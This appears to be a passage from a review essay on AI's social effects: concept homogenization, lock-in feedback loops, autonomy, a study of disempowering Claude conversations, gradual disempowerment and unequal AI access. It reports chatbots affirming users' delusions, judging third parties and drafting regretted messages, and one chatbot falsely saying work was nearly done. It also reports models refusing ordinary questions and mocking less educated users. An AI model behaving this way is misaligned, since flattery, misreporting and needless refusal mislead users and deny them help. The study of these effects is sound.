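Sourati and colleagues give an example of such a difference. In earlier research, Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals by ecological relationships such as shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. If Menominee children used a chatbot for schoolwork and afterwards sorted animals mainly by biological category, even without the chatbot, that would be a change in a concept, though ordinary lessons could have caused it.

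A convincing study would randomly assign whole schools, because children in the same school talk to each other. Some schools would get a chatbot that explains animals by category, others would get one that explains them by habitat, and the rest would get none until later. The researchers would have the children sort animals unaided before the study, at the end of the year and a year after that. If the children's sorting shifted towards their chatbot's way of explaining animals, and the differences between groups lasted, the chatbots would be the likely cause. For institutions, Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest tracking when a new definition enters official documents and comparing organisations that adopted AI at different times.

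### Whether people come to see themselves as language models

Chatbots might change people's concept of their own minds. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) gives that name to the biased belief that human thought works like an LLM, and proposes two ways it could spread. The first is analogy. If chatbots and people produce similar sentences, people may infer that similar processes produce them. The second is vocabulary. Terms such as "hallucination", "training data" and "next-word prediction" give people a ready way to talk about memory and thought, as hydraulic machines and computers did in earlier periods.

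Capraro argues that the inference is invalid because different processes can produce the same output. Humans have living bodies, needs and relationships, and they are responsible for what they say. Capraro accepts that people also predict and recombine what they have learned, and considers the belief biased only when someone turns these partial similarities into a general account of the mind. LLMorphism is therefore awkward to measure, because a survey could show how many people think of speech as next-word prediction but not whether they are mistaken, which is a question for cognitive science.

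No one has tested the proposal. Capraro says there is no direct evidence of how common the belief is or what effects it has, and presents the social consequences as hypotheses. For example, an employer might come to see staff as replaceable producers of text, or a doctor might focus too much on what patients say and too little on how they look.

A test would have to distinguish how people talk from what they believe. Someone who says "I hallucinated that meeting" has borrowed a word but may think about memory as before. Their concept has changed only if they also draw new conclusions, such as that a colleague's expertise is nothing more than the ability to give a fluent report. Capraro expects this kind of belief to weaken when people attend to the differences between humans and LLMs. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some people to read about those differences.

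### When people and models learn from each other

Companies train models on what people write and on how they rate answers, so when a model influences its users, it can also influence the next model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a population stuck with false beliefs. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade.

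In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users estimate the same unknown quantity, and each keeps receiving new, imperfect measurements of it. Users tell the AI their beliefs, and the AI combines these with its own and reports the result back. Each user multiplies the AI's stated confidence by a weight λ₂, and the AI multiplies each user's stated confidence by a weight λ₁. The users mistakenly treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told it earlier.

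Consider one unit of confidence that the AI sends out. Each user counts it as λ₂ and passes it back, and the AI counts each of the N − 1 replies at λ₁. The unit therefore returns as:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is less than 1, the echo fades and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows on every trip, while new evidence arrives only at a steady rate. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the number is 1. If it were 1.1, an echo would grow to about 117 times its original size after 50 trips (1.1⁵⁰), and later evidence would have little effect.

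This makes lock-in look almost inevitable for a chatbot with a billion users, but only if the weights stay the same as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each member of a group less weight when the group is larger. If the AI gives its users a total weight of 1, so that λ₁ = 1 / (N − 1), the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1. This is much more demanding, because users must give the AI's confidence more than its full stated value.

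The proof also doesn't show how wrong the final belief will be. The group settles on an average that gives more weight to early measurements. If many users make independent errors, that average could be very close to the truth. The risk of a large error is greater when most users start with the same mistake.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small GPT model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority, and language models may drift to extremes for reasons that don't apply to people.

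The third part of the study used WildChat, a collection of 167,062 people's conversations with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely each set of messages spread across it. They concentrated on morality, politics and religion. The variety of these concepts declined over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations, although it should have fallen in both if the loop were strong.

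They also looked for sudden changes when the website switched to a new version of a model, assuming that each version had learned from more recent users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different questions because it is better at particular tasks, without any feedback loop. The data record only what people typed, which may not reflect their beliefs, since someone can ask a chatbot about a narrow set of topics while thinking about many others. Fact-checking and sources of knowledge that don't depend on users would also work against lock-in. A company could run a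 much better test by randomly delaying the updated model for some users.

The lock-in hypothesis is easy to confuse with model collapse, in which a model trained on the output of earlier models gradually loses the rare patterns in the original human data. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research showing that developers can avoid collapse if they keep the human data and add synthetic data to it. Lock-in and recursive semantic normalization change a population rather than a model, and normalization can happen even if nobody retrains a model, as when the school's marking guide spreads a phrase among teachers. The processes are still connected, because human speech has absorbed some of the models' habits and, as Yakura and colleagues point out, is no longer a fully independent source of fresh data.

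### Why variety matters, and what might restore it

Suppose five laboratories are looking for a treatment, and any one approach has a 30% chance of working. If all five try the same approach, the chance of success is 30%, but if they try five approaches whose chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. Variety also helps people correct mistakes, because people who share all their assumptions find it hard to criticise them. Liapis and Panagopoulos draw on work in philosophy of science which finds that a period of disagreement can stop a community from settling too early on a worse theory.

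There is some evidence that scientists who use AI do better individually while their collective range narrows. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million research papers that found this pattern. The analysis covers older kinds of AI as well as LLMs. Scientists who choose AI may also prefer topics with plenty of data, so the tools may not have caused all of the narrowing.

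Variety is valuable only in some areas. Nothing is lost when everyone agrees on the dose of a medicine, and a field doesn't need five synonyms for "examine". But the laboratories in the example need different approaches, and Burtch found no convergence in those.

Using models from several companies may preserve less variety than one would expect. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that writing converges in style even then. Varying the instructions given to a model looks more promising. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI a range of characters can offset the loss of variety when people develop ideas with it. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) cautions that extra assistants can also distract people. Sourati and colleagues doubt that such methods produce more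 than shallow variety, because a model told to speak for a group often gives the group's average opinion or a stereotype of it. They call research on remedies "nascent".

Users can restore some variety themselves. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o adapted its suggestions once a writer had typed something that pointed to India. Its first suggestion for a public figure was nearly always a Westerner, but no Indian participant ended up writing about the first person it suggested. People who already have a favourite actor can easily reject a chatbot's suggestion, but this may be harder for people who ask for an idea because they don't have one.

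## What AI influence does to human agency

People who ask a chatbot for an idea because they don't have one can still make the idea their own. Nobody works out most of their beliefs from scratch, and someone who learned nearly everything from parents, teachers and newspapers can still think for themselves. So a belief's origin doesn't determine whether it is really the person's own. Philosophers look instead at how the person relates to the belief, but they disagree about which relation matters.

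### When a change of mind is one's own

Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, which roughly means governing one's own life.

On one account, a desire or belief is a person's own if they would stand by it on reflection. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin are its best-known defenders. Frankfurt discusses an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. The craving moves him, but he doesn't identify with it. Later versions add that the person must be able to accept how they came to have the desire or belief, because a thorough manipulator could instil both a desire and the person's approval of it.

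On a second account, autonomy depends on whether the person was responding to reasons, so that different reasons would have led them to think or act differently. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a similar idea to explain when people are responsible for what they do. Others, such as Marina Oshana, argue that autonomy also depends on social conditions, because a person needs real alternatives and enough security to refuse. On this view, someone who must obey another person in everything is not autonomous, even if they sincerely approve of the arrangement.

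Three things could happen when Dana, the accountant, talks to a chatbot about quitting her job. The chatbot might correctly tell her that her pension rights improve in March, so she decides to wait. It might call her plan brave and right, as it would almost anyone's, so she becomes certain she should quit. Or it might draft her resignation letter, which she sends without reading.

| Is it her own? | True argument | Flattering agreement | Letter sent unread |
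|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | Yes | Perhaps only until she learns that the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone | She may endorse delegating the letter, but not words she hasn't seen |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Yes, if a bad argument would have failed | No, since the praise didn't depend on the merits of her plan | Her decision to resign may be, but she never judged the wording |
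| Social conditions | Yes, if she can check the claim and is free to ignore it | Doubtful if nobody else gives her a frank opinion | Depends on whether she had the time and ability to write it herself |

Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved people towards conspiracy theories about as far as it moved them away. If the argument that persuaded Dana was true, but she would have believed an invented pension rule just as readily, her good decision depended more on the chatbot's accuracy than on her own judgment. But requiring her to be able to tell the difference would rule out most ordinary learning, since few people check pension law for themselves. It seems fairer to ask whether she had good reason to rely on the chatbot and would stop if it proved unreliable.

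Flattery is the hardest case for the endorsement account, because Dana may reflect on her decision by discussing it with the same chatbot, which will produce another approving reply. The letter is less unusual than it sounds, since executives sign letters that their assistants wrote. They can do so safely when the assistant knows what they would say, but the chatbot has only the information Dana typed.

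Theories of manipulation divide in a similar way. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as hidden influence. Other philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, or that it exploits a weakness such as loneliness or fatigue. The pension argument isn't manipulation under any of these theories if the chatbot is only answering Dana's question. If a recruitment agency had told the chatbot to pick true facts that would make her leave, the influence would be hidden even though each step of her reasoning was sound.

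Some people notice flattery and welcome it. An account based on weakness covers these cases, but one based on hidden influence can leave them out. Even if the flattery exploits a weakness, there may be no one who is manipulating Dana. Many philosophers think that manipulation requires an intention, and a company that trains on user ratings may have intended only to make a popular product.

The unread letter need not involve manipulation on any of these accounts, because it doesn't change Dana's mind. But something has still gone wrong if her manager now has a letter that Dana doesn't mean, and a study that tested only for manipulation would miss it.

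### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The framework from Sharma and colleagues covers all three cases because it applies whenever a person ends up with distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions, however that happens. Its condition on values resembles endorsement on reflection. Its condition on beliefs goes further than most theories of autonomy, since someone can reason well from misleading evidence and still reach false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues include false beliefs because people who act on them may come to regret it.

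They also separate potential from actual disempowerment. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so every consultation has the potential to disempower the patient. A consultation actually disempowers the patient only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interest. A high score for potential therefore means there is an opportunity for harm.

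The study covered 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. The table gives approximate rates among all conversations, taken from Anthropic's summary of the study.

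| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. The rate for actions is low partly because a "severe" rating requires someone to hand over many decisions in several areas of life. Dana's one unread letter, for example, would not qualify.

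Rates also depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% each for health and wellness and for society and culture. (The figure for relationships is closer to 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary.) The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

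When a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, it was most often because Claude flattered the user by confirming what they already thought. Outright fabrication was rare. The beliefs were most often about what was going on in someone else's mind, such as whether a partner was lying. In the severe cases, Claude answered claims about surveillance or a divine calling with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user built on each reply. In cases involving value judgments, Claude typically judged a person, for example by calling a partner "toxic". In cases involving actions, it mostly wrote complete messages for users to send. Users usually asked for these responses, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and seldom objected to them.

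Signs of actual harm were rarer. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), people appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In about 270 (0.018%), people had apparently taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of an actually distorted value judgment, though one would be hard to recognise from a single conversation.

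By these counts, about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs showed signs that the distortion had happened, compared with one in fifty for actions. The gap may exist because people who adopt a belief tend to say so at once, while those who send a bad message have to return to the same conversation to report it.

### How far to trust the ratings

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy when there are only four, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

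When severe cases are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the count. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. Half of them would be mistakes if the model wrongly rated about one in 190 screened conversations as severe, and 50 labelled conversations are too few to rule that out. The first filter also missed cases, discarding about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test. The researchers checked the classifiers for actual distortion on only a handful of examples. The figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

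### Who is most affected, and what they think of it

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but might make it more likely.

| Factor | What it looks like at its most severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The person is in acute crisis or danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The person's sense of self is bound up with the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
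| Reliance and dependency | The person says they can't get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The person submits to it, sometimes calling it "Master" | 1 in 3,900 |

Vulnerability was by far the most common. About one conversation in 48 showed it at a moderate or severe level, usually because of isolation, relationship trouble or poor mental health. Most of the users in these conversations had some human support, but it had gaps.

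Both potential and actual distortion generally became more common as each factor became more severe. Attachment and authority projection had the strongest links to actual distortion. Some of this association comes from overlapping definitions, since a person who tells a chatbot "I submit to your wisdom" already nearly meets the description of severe value distortion. The same model rated both the factors and the distortions from the same transcript, so one dramatic conversation could raise both scores.

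Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued over several months instead of happening all at once. The increase also appeared within the high-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it.

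People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models alone could also raise the share of rated conversations with disempowering potential, by reducing complaints about failed tasks. If 4 of every 100 rated conversations have disempowering potential and 40 are such complaints, removing 30 of the complaints raises the share from 4% to nearly 6%, even though the 4 conversations haven't changed.

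Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings were also above average where people had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. They were below average where people had acted against their values, but this is almost true by definition, since regret was one of the main signs the classifier used to identify these cases.

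As with sycophancy, training on such ratings could encourage more disempowering replies. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit such replies, and kept the 360 that did so most often in a trial. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each and used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. The more replies there are to choose from, the more the preference model affects which kind is picked. If it favoured disempowering replies, their share would have risen as the number of options increased, but it barely rose or fell. This kind of training apparently neither causes the problem nor fixes it.

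The model that graded these replies sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer who used such a grader to train a chatbot might get one that adds the phrase but still makes people's decisions for them.

### What a transcript cannot show

Each transcript is a single conversation, so the researchers could not see whether someone sent the message, regretted it a month later or had held the same belief for years. The study also had no comparison group of people who sought advice elsewhere. Friends call people's partners "toxic" too, and some of these users might otherwise have asked a fortune-teller. The study did not count the conversations that left people better informed or more able to act on their values. Its data came only from Claude, and other chatbots may have quite different rates.

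*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports more reassuring results from about 250,000 chatbot conversations, rated by who was in charge. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%, mostly when producing documents. But a person can be in charge of a task without acting on their own values. If Dana asks for a furious letter at midnight and approves every line, she is leading the conversation, but she may regret the letter in the morning.

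### Whether feeling capable is evidence of agency

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers. Participants recorded video diaries and gave two-hour interviews in their homes and offices, and the researchers spoke to twelve again later.

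Most felt that AI had made them more capable. Some gains were practical, such as identifying a broken door part from a photograph. People also described thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and handling other people better. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions, but one father in Singapore had learned enough about autism services to judge whether his son's clinicians were any good.

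These gains mattered more to people than the chatbot's mistakes. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult.

Such reports deserve some weight. Rhonda knows far more about what she values than anyone reading her transcripts, and outsiders could check whether she left the cult. But feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt fully in charge while an assistant's suggestions were changing the direction of their essays, and the people in Anthropic's data who adopted false beliefs were pleased with the conversations. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may reduce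 people's abilities later. They also recruited people who were still using AI every day, so they missed anyone who had quit because they found it useless or harmful.

The two studies may describe some of the same people. Participants with unstable lives had the largest gains. Angela, who had lost a parent and was estranged from friends and family, called her chatbot a "big sister" and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A classifier run on her conversations might well have flagged vulnerability, attachment and outsourced decisions. The chatbot helped her act on her own values if her partner and manager were as she described them, but it did the opposite if it had talked her into that description. Neither her confidence nor the transcript is enough to tell which happened.

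Self-doubt seemed to matter as well. Lila, who had little confidence in her writing, kept sending work emails back to the chatbot for revision and then blamed herself for the wasted time. People with more confidence in their judgment switched to another tool when one got stuck.

Feeling in control is therefore good evidence of being in control when the person can see the result, as with the door. It is much weaker evidence when the chatbot also supplied the description the person uses to judge the result. One way to test an influence is to show people how it worked and see whether they still accept it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) took this approach with people who had chatted with an AI companion for a month. Interviewers revealed the companion's programmed conversational strategies in stages and asked who had been steering the conversations.

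A stronger test would ask people to write down their goals and values, randomly give some of them a chatbot for several months, and then ask everyone to judge their decisions against what they had written. The nearest evidence so far concerns well-being instead. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found a clear lasting benefit to well-being.

### Whether losing a skill means losing agency

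Participants in Beacock and colleagues' study worried most about AI's effect on their own minds. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, told himself "You're getting dumb" when he noticed he was about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

The experiments on practising with AI suggest that this worry has some basis, but losing a skill does not always reduce a person's agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go wherever they want using satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

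This seems right about sums but leaves out the terms on which people get the replacement. A navigator whose satellite receiver fails can borrow another or buy a map. If Dana can no longer write a difficult letter without one company's chatbot, she depends on the company's prices and rules, and on what the next version is like. Those who emphasise social conditions would count this as a loss of autonomy even if the chatbot never fails, because someone else could take the ability away.

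Losing a skill to a tool does more harm when people need that skill to check the tool's work. An accountant can safely forget long division as long as she can still tell that a forecast is absurd. If she loses that sense too, she can't judge when to trust her tools, and she may not notice the loss. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the point to governments. In its account, officials hand decisions to AI because human deliberation is slow, their own ability to deliberate weakens, and eventually nobody is competent to challenge the decisions.

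### From individuals to institutions

Someone could keep every skill, hold only true beliefs and act on their own values, and still have no say in how their society develops. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could bring this about for humanity as a whole without any system seizing power. (Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations.) Their argument runs as follows:

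1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also steer them just by being needed, because firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, people are needed less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
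4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a company uses its wealth to shape the law.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

The second step is the most original. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumer spending about 70%, so firms have to consider people both as workers and as customers. When institutions depend on people less, they can ignore them more easily. Governments that live on oil revenue, for example, need their citizens' taxes less and can listen to them less. Even a dictator needs police officers who might refuse an order, but automated police would remove that check.

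Remedies in one system can also shift the burden to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, Dana can still buy food without a job. But she now relies on payments from a state that no longer depends on her taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable and may be richer than ever, but they have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities such as land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

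Ordinary chatbot use could contribute to gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against human-AI teams before they compete against AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects the users' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what anyone wants. This is still conjecture, and gradual disempowerment could also happen without any such distortion.

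*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, gives the most detailed objection to the argument. It argues that if human labour becomes worthless, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people and will still decide what businesses produce and which culture sells. Unless AI systems are working against human interests, the likely result is extreme power for a few people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. It estimates that a scenario in which everyone loses control of well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as the alternatives, though this is a guess.

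This is a good objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it offers little comfort to Dana, who lives on a salary and would have lost her influence either way. The objection still changes what to guard against, because taxes and limits on concentrated ownership would matter more if a few people held the power than if nobody did.

According to the same notes, handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI were wiser and really served their interests. The accounts of autonomy differ on this. Someone who would endorse the arrangement on reflection, and could end it, has arguably used their agency well. If they can't end it, they have lost control even if the AI makes good decisions.

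Another objection is that a slow problem leaves people time to respond, perhaps with AI's help. It is less clear whether they would use that time. In the notes' most plausible version of universal disempowerment, people choose chatbots that flatter them and play down the danger, and companies compete to supply those chatbots. The high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations make it easier to believe that people would choose such chatbots.

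Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies argue, organise and resist, so a steady decline without serious conflict is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to displace those who hold out. History supports Jedlička's view that conflict is likely. But strikes and tax revolts work because someone needs the labour or the money, so resistance would be most effective before AI had replaced much of either.

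Others doubt that losing relative power would be so bad. In a comment on the forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), Matthew Barnett points out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who had much the same needs. Kulveit and colleagues draw a less reassuring comparison, to Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists flourish, but their cultures remain marginal in the states that now govern them.

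## Whether unequal access to AI widens social divisions

Some people could lose influence to others with better AI long before humanity as a whole lost influence to AI. Unequal access becomes social stratification only if it helps divide a society into lasting layers with unequal resources, status and power. Many differences in access never do this. Mobile phones, for example, began as a luxury for the rich, and most adults in the world now have one. Whether unequal access to AI leads to stratification depends largely on what kind of access people lack and whether the gap keeps growing.

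### What access to AI involves

Dana, the accountant, has access to AI in the loosest sense if she can open a chatbot. To get as much from AI as anyone else, she also needs a strong model, permission to use it, good answers in her own language, and the skill to ask for help and check the result. *Beyond Automation* (Lin, 2025) uses the term "second-order digital divide" for the gap between people who merely have the tool and people who can build it into their work.

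Devices are getting more expensive, partly because AI data centres have made memory chips scarce. The market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Free chatbots don't help people who can't afford a phone. Similarly, Lin points out that companies' free trials of paid plans in India don't fix unreliable broadband or old devices.

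Lund and Teel (2026) point out in *AI Literacy* that companies also reserve their most capable models for paying subscribers. A $20 monthly subscription, for example, would take 0.5% of a monthly income of $4,000 but 10% of an income of $200. Heavy use can cost far more. OpenAI spent roughly $2,000 on each of its mathematical problems.

Well-paid work also seems to use more AI per task. Anthropic matched work conversations with Claude to the occupations that normally involve such tasks, so its data don't show what any user earned. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as those matched to the worst-paid third. Differences in what people asked for, such as an app instead of an explanation, account for about 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens.

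Some models are off limits even to people who can pay. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Dana would probably never notice the difference in her own work, but a security firm that Anthropic turned down might see it every day, especially if a competitor had been accepted.

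The US government also influences who gets a new model, and when. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. There are good safety reasons to restrict a model that could help attackers, but these decisions also determine who gets a useful tool first, and people outside the United States have no vote on them.

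The quality of AI answers also depends on the language used. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that models trained mostly on English make more errors in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. In one test of everyday cultural knowledge, models did well on questions about the United States and much worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic.

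Skill in using AI is harder to count than phones or subscriptions, but *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives some idea of how it varies. Of 212 university students who had GPT for an assignment, 75 mainly copied its answers and only 36 mainly checked or corrected them.

Counts of users show some gaps in AI use closing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of users with typically feminine first names, among those whose names could be classified, rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Use was also growing faster in lower-income countries. But educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, so groups with equal numbers of users may not benefit equally.

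### Whether models give some people worse answers

Two people can ask the same model the same question and get different answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this with multiple-choice questions, 1,000 on science and 817 on common misconceptions. They put a short biography, written as if by the user, before each question. One user was a neuroscientist from Boston, and another was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who had little schooling and wrote in broken English.

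One comparison used pairs of user biographies from the same country that were almost identical except for education. The table shows the share of science questions each model got right.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
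| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4 hardly changed, though it lost two or three points with a different set of less educated biographies. Llama did worse with any biography, including the educated American's, so low education can't be the main reason for its drop. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models did worse for the less educated and non-native speakers in the main set of biographies.

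Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. Claude declined to tell one of these users when ovulation usually occurs, though it answered the same question for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those Claude gave to less educated users.

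In some of those replies, Claude seemed to be playing the person in the biography. In one, it wrote that "my schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things". A model that continues text might well slip into the voice of the person who has just spoken, and if it imitated someone with little schooling, it would get science questions wrong. Part of the effect could therefore come from the model confusing its role with the user's, rather than from a lower standard of service, though the user gets a bad answer either way.

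The biographies were also caricatures, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a factual question. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that chatbots with a memory feature can carry personal details from one conversation to the next.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work at a conference in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of late 2026. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) is the closest study, and it tested 34 open-weight models. The researchers had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at several levels of fluency, and had another model grade the replies.

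When one aspect of a prompt's English scored one point higher on a four-point scale, the reply tended to score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. A prompt at the top of the English scale would therefore get a reply 0.12 to 0.42 points better than one at the bottom. Using a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points, so replies to the clumsiest and most polished prompts could differ in quality as much as replies from models of quite different sizes.

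Foreign-sounding grammar probably did not cause the worse replies. When Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse replies. One of the most important aspects of a prompt was "content", meaning how fully it developed its ideas, so a native speaker who writes a vague request would also get a worse reply. The researchers graded only the first reply, and a user can ask again, though this takes time that a fluent user saves.

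In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect separately. Two small open-weight models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the request was written in African American or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero, and the replies were slightly closer to a reference text than replies to standard English. The replies to dialect were also more negative, especially about politics and religion.

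Other tests don't show one consistent direction either:

- *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that cues to identity in a user's writing changed medical advice, and that models recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants but higher ones for women than for men.
- In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language.
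- *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), a small audit of GPT-4 and a Llama model, found no refusals of ordinary requests for advice from any of eight identity groups.

Models clearly respond to who the user seems to be, and GPT-5.2 shows that the problem persisted after the models of 2024. But the evidence that models generally give less educated people worse responses comes mostly from one old model, Claude 3 Opus.

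### Why AI narrows some gaps and widens others

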